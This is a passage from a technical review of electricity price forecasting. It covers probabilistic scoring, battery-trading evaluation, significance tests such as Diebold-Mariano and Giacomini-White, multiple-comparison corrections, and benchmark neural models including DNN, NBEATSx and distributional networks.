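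Lipiecki and Weron warn that some papers in the field report the average pinball loss as CRPS, which gives half the true value. These include the 2023 paper that introduced the distributional network and a 2024 paper on converting point forecasts into distributions, both of which Weron co-wrote. A reader comparing one of these figures with a correctly calculated CRPS could conclude that one model had half the error of another when the two were equally good.

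Comparing a reported CRPS with the same model's MAE gives a rough check on whether the CRPS includes the factor of two. In the results of Lipiecki and Weron and of Hirsch and Ziel, the CRPS is between about 70% and 85% of the MAE, so a CRPS of around 40% of the MAE probably omits the factor.

Statisticians call a score proper if no forecast can do better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The CRPS is strictly proper for a single price, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. But it scores each hour separately, so it doesn't measure how well a forecast captures the way prices move together across hours. Hirsch and Ziel tested three versions of a model with identical hourly distributions but different assumptions about this dependence. All three had a CRPS of 10.77, while the energy score, which extends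 the CRPS to all 24 prices at once, was 65.0 for the version that treated the hours as independent and 62.7 for the other two.

### From a forecast to a trade

Error measures describe the quality of a forecast, not its value to the person using it. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron make this distinction in *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), following earlier work by Murphy, and note that no standard procedure exists for measuring economic value. Batteries have since become a popular test case because their operators earn money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive.

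Lipiecki and Weron use a battery that stores 1 megawatt-hour and completes at most one cycle a day. If it charges at price $p_b$ and later discharges at price $p_s$, the profit is

$$\pi = \eta\, p_s - \frac{1}{\eta}\, p_b - C$$

where η is the efficiency of charging and of discharging, 0.95 each way, and C is an operating cost of €25 per cycle. The trader uses the forecasts to find the pair of hours with the highest predicted profit. With unlimited bids, the trader then buys and sells in those hours at whatever price the auction sets, as long as the predicted profit is positive.

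Here is one trade with invented prices:

| | Buy | Sell | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 14:00 at €38 | 20:00 at €130 | €58.50 |
| Actual result | 14:00 at €57 | 20:00 at €120 | €29.00 |
| Perfect foresight | 13:00 at €47.50 | 19:00 at €140 | €58.00 |

At the actual prices, the sale brings in 0.95 × 120 = €114. The purchase costs 57 / 0.95 = €60 and the cycle costs €25, which leaves a profit of €29. A trader who had known all the prices would have chosen different hours and earned €58, so the forecast-based trade earned half of the possible profit. In a five-year test, Lipiecki and Weron found that the best unlimited-bid strategies earned 83% to 93% of the perfect-foresight profit, depending on the country.

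Quantile-based bids add price limits. The trader picks a level α, say 80%, and sets the limits at the ends of the central 80% range of the forecast distribution. The buy order's maximum price is then the 90% quantile for 14:00, and the sell order's minimum price is the 10% quantile for 20:00. If the maximum is €55, the buy order fails because the actual price is €57. Lipiecki and Weron link the two orders in a "loop bid", which the exchange executes as a pair or not at all, so the sale fails too and the profit is zero. With α at 90%, the limits might be €65 and €90, and the trade would go through.

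A higher α therefore means more trades and more risk, but labels differ between papers. In *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023), Nitka and Weron note that higher values of their "risk appetite" correspond to more risk aversion.

The assumed battery affects profit at least as much as the bids do. *Beyond RMSE and MAE* (Maciejowska, 2025) uses efficiencies of 0.97 and 0.98 and a cost of €23.26, which would raise the profit on the trade above from €29 to about €35. Serafin and Weron assume 90% efficiency each way and a cost of €100 per cycle, under which the same trade loses €55.

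### How a worse forecast can earn more

Hirsch and Ziel show that quantile-based trading can reward dishonest forecasts. Exaggerating the uncertainty raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit, so the exchange accepts more trades, but the average accepted trade earns less. The exaggeration increases total profit if the gain from extra trades outweighs the lower profit per trade.

Their simulations include a case in which the buying price has a mean of €50, the selling price has a mean of €100, and both have a standard deviation of €10. If the two prices are independent and normally distributed, and we ignore battery losses and costs, setting the buy limit at the true 90% quantile and the sell limit at the true 10% quantile lets 81% of trades go through. These trades earn €53.90 each on average, or €43.70 per day. If the forecaster reports double the true standard deviation, 99%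 of trades go through and earn €50.30 each on average, or €49.80 per day, which is 14% more than with the true forecast.

When the prices are closer together and more volatile, exaggerating can reduce profits instead, because some of the extra trades lose money. No simple rule can therefore correct for the bias.

Price limits also don't account for the correlation between hourly prices. Suppose a power plant failure raises every price of the day by €30. The gap between the 14:00 and 20:00 prices stays the same, so the trade is about as profitable, but the 14:00 price now exceeds the buying limit and the order fails. Hirsch and Ziel find that positive correlation between the hours makes a quantile-based trade less likely to go through but also makes its profit less risky.

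Unlimited bids are harder to exploit in this way, but the profit from them depends on only a small part of the forecast. Suppose the cheapest hour has an expected price of €50, and the most expensive hour comes later and has an expected price of €150. A forecast that gets these two right can put the other 22 hours anywhere in between and still lead to the same trade and profit as a perfect forecast. A battery that takes four hours to charge would expose the errors, because its owner must also find the next cheapest hours. Profit from this kind of trading is therefore not a strictly proper score, even when the trader makes the best possible use of the forecast.

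Unlimited-bid profit only weakly separated the models in Lipiecki and Weron's German test. The least accurate model had an MAE 70% higher than the most profitable model's but earned only 8% less.

In their own case study, Hirsch and Ziel compared seven models on German prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. When the battery owner maximised expected profit, the most accurate models produced the most profit. When the owner instead tried to protect profits on bad days, a version of LEAR often produced more profit than those models, even though its CRPS was 13.5 and theirs was 10.8. The extra profit came from taking risks that its forecasts had badly underestimated. At the most cautious setting, profits should have fallen below a level implied by the forecasts on one day in ten, but they did so on about three in ten.

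Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting profits alongside strictly proper scores and checks on decision quality, never in place of them. This seems right for comparing models in general. A company that operates one battery under one fixed rule has a better case for choosing the model that earns the most, but a small change to the battery could change which model that is.

### Fitting a model to the profit

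The most accurate forecasts may not be the most profitable, so a forecaster might do better by fitting the model to something closer to profit. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, the model with the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and market did not lead on any economic measure. On German data, improvements in accuracy and profit per trade appeared unrelated, although the link was clearer in Spain and New England. In *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) got the highest profit per trade by choosing models according to how often prices stayed within the forecast quantiles in the hours traded.

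Serafin and Weron tested the idea directly. They fitted small regressions to German prices several times, changing only the loss function, the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. The options were squared error, absolute error, sMAPE, pinball loss at levels from 10% to 90%, and a new "directional" loss for models that predict the gap y between the prices of two hours:

$$|y - \hat{y}| + \max(0,\, -3y\hat{y})$$

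The second term is zero if the forecast has the right sign. If it has the wrong sign, the trader would buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one, and the term adds a large penalty. On the model's transformed scale, a forecast of 1 gives a loss of 2 when the actual gap is 3, and a loss of 5 when the actual gap is −1.

They then used the forecasts to trade a battery from 2021 to 2024, placing unlimited bids whenever the predicted gap exceeded a threshold. Models fitted to the directional loss, or to the pinball loss at low quantile levels, gave the most consistent results by profit per trade and by the Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit). Using a low quantile makes a trader cautious because even a pessimistic estimate of the gap has to exceed the threshold. Models fitted to sMAPE did poorly throughout.

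The results do not show whether absolute or squared error is better overall. Models fitted to squared error did better in 2021 and 2022 and had the highest total profits in the crisis year of 2022, while those fitted to absolute error did better in 2023 and 2024. The study is also a limited guide to the best loss function for larger models, because its regressions had about 20 inputs, it covered one country, and the factor of 3 in the directional loss was arbitrary.

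Its findings on how to measure profit may be more useful. When Serafin and Weron ignored the battery's operating cost, the models that traded most often had the highest total profits. With a cost of €100 per cycle, many of those trades lost money, and more selective models usually earned more. They therefore recommend profit per trade and the Sharpe ratio over total profit. However, profit per trade can favour trading too rarely, since it rose with the threshold for every model they tested. A trader could maximise it by trading on only a few exceptional days a year.

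A trader with perfect price forecasts can still lose money if the trading rule is poor. In 2021, some of Serafin and Weron's models had a higher profit per trade than a "crystal ball" benchmark with perfect foresight. If the rule is to trade when the predicted gap exceeds €50, and trading costs €100, a trader with perfect foresight would trade on a gap of €55 and lose €45, while a trader with a wrong forecast of €49 would not trade. Lipiecki and Weron avoid this by subtracting the cost before deciding whether to trade, which makes their perfect-foresight figure an upper limit on total profit.

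## Testing whether a difference is more than chance

On the two years of Nord Pool test data, the averaged DNNs had an MAE of 1.667 and the averaged LEAR models 1.738. The DNNs were not more accurate every day, and with a different mix of windy weeks and cold spells the gap of 0.071 might have been larger, smaller or negative. A significance test estimates how likely a gap at least this large would be by chance if the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate in the long run. Lago and colleagues found that most publications on electricity price forecasting compare errors without running such a test.

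### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It starts from the loss differential, the difference between two forecasts' losses over the same period. For a day of 24 prices and absolute errors, this is

$$\Delta_d = \sum_{h=1}^{24} |\varepsilon^A_{d,h}| - \sum_{h=1}^{24} |\varepsilon^B_{d,h}|$$

where $\varepsilon^A_{d,h}$ and $\varepsilon^B_{d,h}$ are the errors of forecasts A and B on day d in hour h. If LEAR's absolute errors on a Tuesday add up to €45 and the DNN's to €38, the differential is €7 in the DNN's favour. Subtracting removes a lot of noise, because both models tend to miss the same spikes. A power plant failure that adds €300 to each model's total leaves the differential unchanged.

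The test statistic divides the average differential $\hat{\mu}$ by its standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$ and multiplies by the square root of the number of days N:

$$\text{DM} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

If the forecasts are equally accurate and N is large, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution, so it is above 1.64 in 5% of cases. The method works with almost any loss, including squared errors and the CRPS, and the forecast errors don't have to be normally distributed.

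The Nord Pool gap of 0.071 per hour is about 1.70 per day. The standard deviation of 20 in the table is assumed for this example, but anyone could calculate the real one from the forecasts in the open library.

| | Four weeks | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 28 | 728 |
| Average daily differential | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Standard deviation (assumed) | 20 | 20 |
| DM statistic | 0.45 | 2.30 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.33 | 0.01 |

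If the forecasts were equally good, a gap this large in the DNNs' favour would appear about 1% of the time over two years and a third of the time over four weeks. If the DNNs' true advantage were exactly 1.70 a day, a test at the 5% level would detect it only 12% of the time with four weeks of data and 74% of the time with two years. This is another reason to distrust the four-week tests that used to be common in the field.

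### When one day resembles the next

The calculation above treats the 728 days as independent, but they probably aren't. A model that underestimates the effect of a week of expensive gas will do so for several days in a row, and the other model will be more accurate throughout. Each new day then adds less information than the formula implies.

The correction replaces the variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$ with the long-run variance

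$$\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma_k$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differentials k days apart. If the correlation is ρ from one day to the next, ρ² over two days, and so on, the variance grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between successive days (assumed) | Equivalent number of independent days | DM statistic | One-sided p-value |
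|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 728 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 485 | 1.88 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 243 | 1.33 | 0.09 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the Nord Pool result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. In practice, researchers estimate the covariances from the data, often with the Newey-West method, which gives less weight to covariances across longer gaps and ignores those beyond a chosen limit. Diebold and Mariano designed their test to allow for errors correlated over time, and Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. However, the formula Lago and colleagues give for electricity prices uses the plain standard deviation, with no correction for correlation over time.

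*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that, even with the correction, the test becomes less able to detect real differences as the correlation grows. Beyond a certain point, it has no power and wrongly rejects equal accuracy when the forecasts are equally good.

### One daily test or 24 hourly ones

A day-ahead model makes all 24 forecasts at once from the same information. If the wind forecast is wrong, most of the day's errors go in the same direction. The errors for the 17,472 hourly prices in two years therefore shouldn't be treated as independent observations.

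Assume that the differentials of any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.3. A test that treated every hour as independent would then give a statistic of 6.5 for the Nord Pool gap, compared with 2.3 from the daily test. The hourly result would look conclusive only because the test had counted much of the same information many times.

Lago and colleagues recommend either of two variants. One adds up each day's losses, as above, and runs a single test. The other runs a separate test for each hour of the day and counts the hours in which one forecast is significantly better. The hourly variant is the default in the epftoolbox function documented in *Diebold-Mariano test*.

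Hourly tests can show that a network is better only at certain times, such as the evening, which matters to a battery owner. But they can miss a small advantage spread over the whole day. With the same assumed correlation and an equal gap in every hour, each hourly test would give a statistic of 1.3 and a p-value of 0.09, so none of the 24 would be significant at the 5% level, though the daily test is.

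Separate hourly tests can also produce false alarms. If two forecasts are equally good, the first will appear significantly better at the 5% level in 1.2 of the 24 hours on average, purely by chance. With 96 quarter-hourly prices, the average rises to 4.8. The daily test is better for an overall comparison.

Daily tests with squared errors could favor different forecasts depending on how each day's loss is calculated. Lago and colleagues' formula takes the square root of each day's sum of squared errors before subtracting, so a single extreme day counts for less than it does in the RMSE. Lipiecki and Weron instead use each day's mean squared error.

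### The Giacomini-White test

Some recent studies of electricity prices replace the Diebold-Mariano test with one from Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, which appeared in a journal in 2006. The Diebold-Mariano null hypothesis is that the differential averages zero. Giacomini and White's is that its expected value is zero every day, given everything known the day before:

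$$E[\Delta_d \mid \mathcal{F}_{d-1}] = 0$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{d-1}$ stands for the information available on day d-1. If the hypothesis is true, nobody can predict which forecast will do better tomorrow.

If a neural network and a linear model are each more accurate on half the days, by the same margin, their average losses are equal and the Diebold-Mariano test has no difference to detect. But if those days come in long streaks, a forecaster could still gain by using whichever model was more accurate the day before. Giacomini and White suggest a rule of this kind for choosing the next forecast.

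The test can take the form of a regression of the differential on things known the day before:

$$\Delta_d = \phi' X_{d-1} + e_d$$

$X_{d-1}$ usually contains a constant and one or more earlier differentials, $\phi$ holds their coefficients, and $e_d$ is the unexplained part. With only the constant, this is the Diebold-Mariano test. The null hypothesis is that all the coefficients are zero. To test it, the researcher multiplies the number of days by R², here the share of the differential's sum of squares that the regression explains, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. At the 5% level, the threshold is 3.84 for one coefficient and 5.99 for two. (This shortcut assumes that the differential is equally variable every day, which is doubtful for electricity prices. Giacomini and White give another version that doesn't need the assumption.)

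The choice of $X$ can determine whether the test finds a significant difference. In the Nord Pool example with independent days, the constant alone gives a statistic of 5.25, above the threshold of 3.84. Adding yesterday's differential, if it explains nothing, leaves the statistic at about 5.25 but raises the threshold to 5.99, so the result is no longer significant. Giacomini and White warn that irrelevant variables weaken the test, while leaving out a relevant one can hide a real difference. Papers should therefore state what $X$ contained.

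A significant result is also harder to interpret, because the differential may be predictable even if neither forecast is better on average. In Lipiecki and Weron's Spanish results, the pretrained model Mitra had an MAE of 12.64 and the distributional network 12.66, yet the one-sided test was significant in Mitra's favour at the 10% level. For so small an average gap to be significant by itself over 1,826 days, the standard deviation of the daily difference in MAE would have to be about €1 or less, which is implausible for two such different models. The result more likely reflects days on which the winner was predictable, so it is not good evidence that Mitra is more accurate overall.

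Giacomini and White's test also compares whole forecasting methods, including the calibration window, so LEAR with 8 weeks of data and LEAR with 4 years count as two methods. Earlier theory compared models at the coefficients they would reach with unlimited data, which favours a large, correct model even if it forecasts badly when fitted on 49 days. The window must have a maximum length, so the test doesn't cover models refitted on an ever-growing history.

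### An objection to the conditional test

Zhu and Timmermann (2020) argue in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the conditional null hypothesis is practically never true. Under squared error, it requires the expected price to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts every day. Giacomini and White's simulations met this condition only because they constructed each outcome as the midpoint of two forecasts plus random noise. There is no reason to expect this of electricity prices, especially when the forecasts contain estimation errors. If Zhu and Timmermann are right, rejecting the hypothesis provides little information because it was already known to be false.

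Two forecasts can be equally accurate on average, but Zhu and Timmermann show that a test of this simpler hypothesis is unreliable if it doesn't correct for correlation between days. Refitting on a moving window creates this correlation even if price shocks are independent, because successive forecasts share most of their training data. In one simulation with skewed shocks, a window of 30 observations and 1,000 test observations, an uncorrected test at the 5% level wrongly rejected equal accuracy 10.4% of the time, and the Newey-West correction lowered this only to 9.5%. The uncorrected statistic is almost identical to the Diebold-Mariano formula in Lago and colleagues' review.

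The simulation compared a moving average with a constant forecast of zero, which is very different from comparing LEAR with a neural network. With milder skew, the uncorrected test rejected the null hypothesis slightly too rarely. But electricity prices are strongly skewed, so the warning seems relevant.

Zhu and Timmermann recommend dividing the test period into K blocks and applying an ordinary t-test to the block averages. In the simulation above, this test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 4.8% of the time. The two years of Nord Pool data divide into eight blocks of 91 days. If the block averages varied as much as they would with independent days, the statistic would again be 2.3, but with only eight averages the p-value would be about 0.03 instead of 0.01. Correlation between days would make the block averages vary more and so lower the statistic, without the correlation having to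 be estimated. The method still assumes that the differential behaves similarly throughout the test period, which is hard to defend when that period includes the 2021–2022 price crisis.

### What a significant result leaves open

The Nord Pool gap could be small despite its p-value of 0.01. With the assumed standard deviation and independent days, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.13 euros per megawatt-hour, or from 0.6% to 7.6% of LEAR's error. A gap at the lower end would hardly justify the longer computing time. Between two very similar models, an even smaller gap can be statistically significant. If the daily standard deviation were 2 instead of 20, a gap of 0.4% would give the same p-value. A power company would learn more from the interval than from the p-value.

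The result also applies only to the market and period tested. In Lipiecki and Weron's study, the pretrained model Chronos-2 was more accurate than the distributional network in Poland, significantly so at the 1% level, but had a higher MAE in Germany and Spain. Rankings can reverse over time too, as those of the DNN and LEAR did in Germany after the price crisis.

The test also does not establish that one kind of model is better than another. In a 2015 retrospective on the test, Diebold cautioned that it was meant to compare forecasts, not models, and that researchers can often compare models better with the full sample. Hansen and Timmermann, commenting on that paper, point out that the test would have been much less successful if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because such data are scarce.

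A test using only the best of the four Nord Pool DNNs would compare one lucky set of forecasts with LEAR. Full-sample methods are also difficult to use here, because they usually penalise a model for its number of coefficients, which is a poor guide to how flexible a network is after early stopping. The most useful precaution is probably to repeat the tuning and test several networks.

### Many models, many tests

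Lago and colleagues compared ten sets of forecasts in each market, which took 90 one-sided tests per market. If all ten had been equally accurate, an average of 4 or 5 of those tests would still have been significant at the 5% level. Chance is unlikely to explain their main finding, that the averaged DNNs significantly outperformed all nine others in all five markets, but it could explain some of the isolated differences between single models.

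Larger comparisons have more of these false positives. In *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hornek and colleagues evaluated 26 models in five countries with daily Diebold-Mariano tests at the 10% level. Testing every pair in both directions would take 650 tests per country, and about 65 would be significant by chance if the models were equally good. Lipiecki and Weron compared nine pretrained models with two baselines in three markets on three error measures. That makes 162 tests, so about 16 could reach the 10% level by chance.

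The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Nord Pool p-value of 0.011 would remain significant with four tests, for which the threshold is 0.0125, but not with five. The correction is often too strict because tests on the same days overlap heavily.

Other methods take account of the overlap. The tests of White (2000) and Hansen (2005) compare many models with one baseline and check whether the best model's lead is larger than chance would produce among that many models if all were only as good as the baseline. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, deal with models that may produce the same forecasts, as can happen with LEAR when the LASSO gives a newly added input a coefficient of zero. The Diebold-Mariano statistic then becomes zero divided by zero, so they add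 a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator to keep it usable.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, compares models without a baseline. The researcher starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher removes the worst model and tests the rest again, until no significant difference remains. With enough data, a 90% set contains the best model at least 90% of the time. If the test period is short or noisy, many models stay in the set because there is too little information to tell them apart.

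A model confidence set suits a table of 26 models better than hundreds of pairwise tests, but it is not part of the field's standard toolkit. Lago and colleagues name the Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests as the two most widely used for electricity prices, and their library provides those two. Their checklist requires a significance test but no adjustment for the number of tests. Hornek and colleagues also describe only pairwise tests, as do Lipiecki and Weron. A model confidence set would require no refitting, since it uses the same daily losses as the pairwise tests.

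## Neural networks trained on one market: how they are built and how they compare

Most neural forecasters of electricity prices learn from the history of a single market. The most thoroughly tested, the DNN, comes from *Forecasting spot electricity prices* (Lago Garcia, De Ridder and De Schutter, 2018), which compared 27 models on a year of Belgian prices from 2015 and 2016. A later review, also led by Jesus Lago, made the DNN the field's standard. The other deep models in the 2018 study were two recurrent networks, which process a series step by step and retain information from earlier steps, and a convolutional network, which scans the series for short patterns. The statistical models included large regressions fitted with the LASSO and the elastic net. The significance tests for all 27 models are published in Lago, De Ridder and De Schutter's *Diebold-Mariano test results for paper "Forecasting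 spot electricity prices"*.

Lago and colleagues chose the DNN as a baseline because it was among the best machine learning models in that study and is simple to use. They wrote in 2020 that more complex networks might be more accurate, but that they had found no sound evidence of this.

### From 241 inputs to 24 prices

The DNN chooses from nearly the same inputs as LEAR. It has the same 240 past prices and exogenous values, plus one number from 1 to 7 for the day of the week, where LEAR has seven separate indicators. The selected inputs pass through two hidden layers:

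$$h_1 = g(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = g(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad \hat{p} = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, the tables $W$ and the constants $b$ are the weights to be fitted, $g$ is the nonlinear function, and $\hat{p}$ is the list of 24 forecast prices.

The network computes all 24 hourly prices from the same hidden layers. If one unit learns to respond to low wind combined with high demand, the forecasts for every hour can use it, whereas each of LEAR's 24 regressions learns only from its own hour. This sharing seems to improve accuracy, since networks that output the whole day were significantly more accurate than separate networks for each hour on data from five power exchanges.

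A network of this kind can easily have more weights than there are prices to learn from. With all 241 inputs and hidden layers of, say, 200 and 100 units, it has 70,924 weights. Four years of history, minus the 42 weeks that the procedure sets aside, contain 27,888 hourly prices. The 24 LEAR regressions together have 5,928 coefficients.

Fitting starts from random weights. The software forecasts a batch of past days, measures the absolute errors, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces them. To limit overfitting, early stopping ends training once the error on the 42 weeks set aside stops falling. Dropout and an L1 penalty are optional further safeguards. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them, and the L1 penalty discourages large weights, as in the LASSO.

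### Why four searches find four networks

An automatic search first chooses the DNN's inputs and network size together. Eleven yes-or-no switches control the inputs. Each of the first ten adds or removes a block of 24 values, such as all the prices from two days earlier, and the last adds or removes the day of the week. The search must therefore keep or drop all 24 prices of an earlier day together, whereas the LASSO can keep the midnight price and drop the other 23.

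Eight more hyperparameters cover the number of units per layer, the nonlinear activation function, the dropout rate, the learning rate (the step size in training), the strength of the L1 penalty, the starting weights, the scaling of the data and a technique that keeps values inside the network in a stable range.

The search method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides the combinations tried so far into good and bad ones, estimates which settings are more common among the good ones, and tries more of those. Lago and colleagues ran 1,500 trials for each network and noticed little improvement after the first 1,000. They then kept the inputs and settings fixed for the whole test and refitted only the weights each day, on the latest four years of data.

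Searches end at different combinations because each one starts from a different random point and favors settings that did well in its early trials. With unlimited trials, they would all end at the same best combination, but 1,500 trials cannot cover even the 2,048 possible settings of the 11 switches, let alone the other hyperparameters. The candidate networks are also hard to tell apart, because a flexible model can compensate for a missing input or a smaller layer in many ways.

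Networks with similar errors on the validation data can still differ in accuracy on new data, as in the Nord Pool example. The 2021 journal version replaced those four networks with four others, and the MAEs of all eight range from 1.712 to 2.118. The worst network was less accurate than every individual LEAR model. Averaging the forecasts of the first four networks gave an MAE of 1.667, and averaging those of the second four gave 1.683, a difference of 1%. Averaging therefore makes the result more repeatable as well as more accurate. In the 2020 results, it reduced the error by 5% to 8% compared with a typical single network, depending on the market.

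### The comparison in five markets

The table shows the results for the averages of four LEAR models and four DNNs. The LEAR columns apply to both versions.

| Market | LEAR rMAE | DNN rMAE, 2020 | DNN rMAE, 2021 | LEAR RMSE | DNN RMSE, 2020 | DNN RMSE, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 0.420 | 0.403 | 0.407 | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| PJM | 0.476 | 0.439 | 0.452 | 5.13 | 4.64 | 5.04 |
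| Belgium | 0.604 | 0.573 | 0.578 | 15.97 | 16.13 | 15.97 |
| France | 0.543 | 0.533 | 0.527 | 10.68 | 11.74 | 11.87 |
| Germany | 0.395 | 0.377 | 0.374 | 6.51 | 6.00 | 5.93 |

The networks had a lower rMAE than LEAR in every market, by 2% to 8% in the 2020 version and 3% to 5% in the later one. The second set of networks matched LEAR's RMSE in Belgium, where the first set had done worse, but LEAR's RMSE was still 10% lower in France.

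The significance tests changed slightly too. With the second set of networks, the averaged DNNs' lead over the averaged LEAR in Nord Pool was no longer significant.

The German LEAR figures in the table are corrected. The journal version gave the averaged LEAR an rMAE of 0.433, which made the DNNs look 14% better. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2021), in *Erratum to "Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices"*, lowered the figure to 0.395, which reduces the DNNs' advantage to 5%. They note that their conclusions stand, and the ranking is the same. But researchers who take the German baseline from the uncorrected article will compare their models with an error that is almost 10% too high.

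Single networks performed much worse than averaged ones. Of the 40 single networks in the two versions, 34 had a lower MAE than the best single LEAR model in their market, but only 12 had a lower MAE than the average of four LEAR models. None of the eight networks for France was among those 12.

The Belgian result deserves slightly less weight than the others. The study that singled out the DNN from 27 models used Belgian prices from 2015 and 2016, the same two years as the Belgian test period in the five-market comparison, so the design had in effect already performed well on some of the test prices. This does not affect the results for Nord Pool and PJM, whose test periods begin at the end of 2016.

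### The bar for a new model

Under Lago and colleagues' rule, a fast new model need only beat LEAR, while a slower one must beat the DNN. The rule is based on the difference in speed between the two benchmarks. On their laptop, refitting one LEAR model was 30 to 100 times faster than refitting one DNN.

The gap is much smaller on other computers. In *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables*, the NBEATSx paper, refitting took 19 seconds for LEAR on an ordinary processor and 51 seconds for the DNN on a graphics processor. In El Mahtout and Ziel's *Electricity Price Forecasting*, a two-year test took one and a half to two hours for LEAR and four and a half to six for the DNN. When the DNN takes only about three times as long as LEAR, computing time is a much weaker reason to excuse a new model from having to beat the DNN.

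### NBEATSx

NBEATSx extends NBEATS, a general forecasting network that uses only a series' own past. It consists of a chain of blocks, each of which explains part of the price and passes on what it could not explain. A block receives the past week's 168 hourly prices and, if the tuning procedure chooses to include them, the exogenous variables. A small network inside the block turns these into coefficients, which the block multiplies by a set of basic curves. The result is a forecast of the next 24 hours and a reconstruction of the past week, the "backcast". The next block works on the remainder:

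$$y^{\text{back}}_{b+1} = y^{\text{back}}_{b} - \hat{y}^{\text{back}}_{b}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_b \hat{y}^{\text{for}}_{b}$$

The final forecast $\hat{y}$ is the sum of the blocks' forecasts.

In the interpretable version, the basic curves are polynomials for the trend, sine and cosine waves for the daily cycle, and the exogenous variables themselves. An analyst can see how much each part contributes to the forecast. For 19:00 tomorrow, the trend block might contribute €60, the cycle €25 and the wind and demand forecasts −€15, for a total of €70. In the generic version, the blocks output the 24 values directly instead of using fixed curves, and a convolutional network summarises the exogenous variables.

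The comparison between NBEATSx and the older models is unusually even. Two of the five people who developed NBEATSx, Marcjasz and Weron, had also worked on the five-market benchmark. The team used the same datasets, test periods, search method and number of trials as for the DNN, refitted every model daily, and averaged four networks for both NBEATSx and the DNN. NBEATSx had the small advantages of a full week of past prices instead of four selected days and a full year of validation data instead of 42 weeks.

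| MAE | Small regression with exogenous variables | NBEATS, past prices only | LEAR | DNN | NBEATSx, generic | NBEATSx, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 2.01 | 2.08 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| PJM | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.90 |
| Belgium | 7.19 | 6.84 | 6.14 | 5.87 | 5.95 | 6.11 |
| France | 4.56 | 4.74 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Germany | 4.36 | 5.31 | 3.61 | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.29 |

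The interpretable version of NBEATSx was significantly more accurate than the DNN in Nord Pool, France and Germany, and the generic version was in Nord Pool and Germany. The DNN had the lowest MAE in PJM and Belgium, though not significantly. NBEATSx improved on the DNN by at most 6%, and LEAR had the lowest RMSE in France. NBEATSx also took about 50% longer to refit than the DNN. It is probably the better model on these data, but a forecaster who already runs four DNNs would gain little from it in two of the five markets.

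(The NBEATSx paper's rMAEs use the naive forecast that copies the previous day's prices from Tuesday to Friday, so the averaged DNN scores 0.53 in Nord Pool instead of 0.407.)

The two leftmost columns show that adding exogenous variables to NBEATS cut its error by 13% in Belgium and 38% in Germany, far more than any difference between LEAR, the DNN and NBEATSx. In three of the five markets, a small regression given demand and wind forecasts beat a deep network without them. On 18 December 2017, when high demand pushed up Nordic prices, the NBEATS forecast was much too low, while the interpretable NBEATSx came a lot closer.

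### A network that forecasts a distribution

The distributional network, or DDNN, differs from the DNN only in its last layer, which outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for each hour instead of a single price. Marcjasz and co-authors presented it in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022; journal version 2023). A normal distribution has two parameters, the mean and standard deviation, so the network needs 48 outputs for the 24 hours of the day. Johnson's SU distribution has four, so it needs 96.

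Johnson's SU suits electricity prices because it can be lopsided and have heavy tails. A price P that follows it can be written as

$$P = \xi + \lambda \sinh\left(\frac{Z - \gamma}{\delta}\right)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable, ξ sets the location, λ the scale, γ the skew and δ the weight of the tails. With ξ = 100, λ = 20, γ = −0.5 and δ = 1, the median price is about €110, and nine times out of ten the price falls between €72 and €184. The range extends €74 above the median but only €38 below it, as a forecaster would want for an evening with a risk of scarcity. A normal distribution would have to put the same distance on both sides.

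Training such a network requires a loss that rewards a realistic width. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the forecast gave a high probability density to the price that occurred. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(p - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The loss is higher when the predicted standard deviation is too small or too large. If the forecast mean is €100 and the price turns out to be €120, a standard deviation of €10 gives a loss of 4.3, €20 gives 3.5, and €80 gives 4.4.

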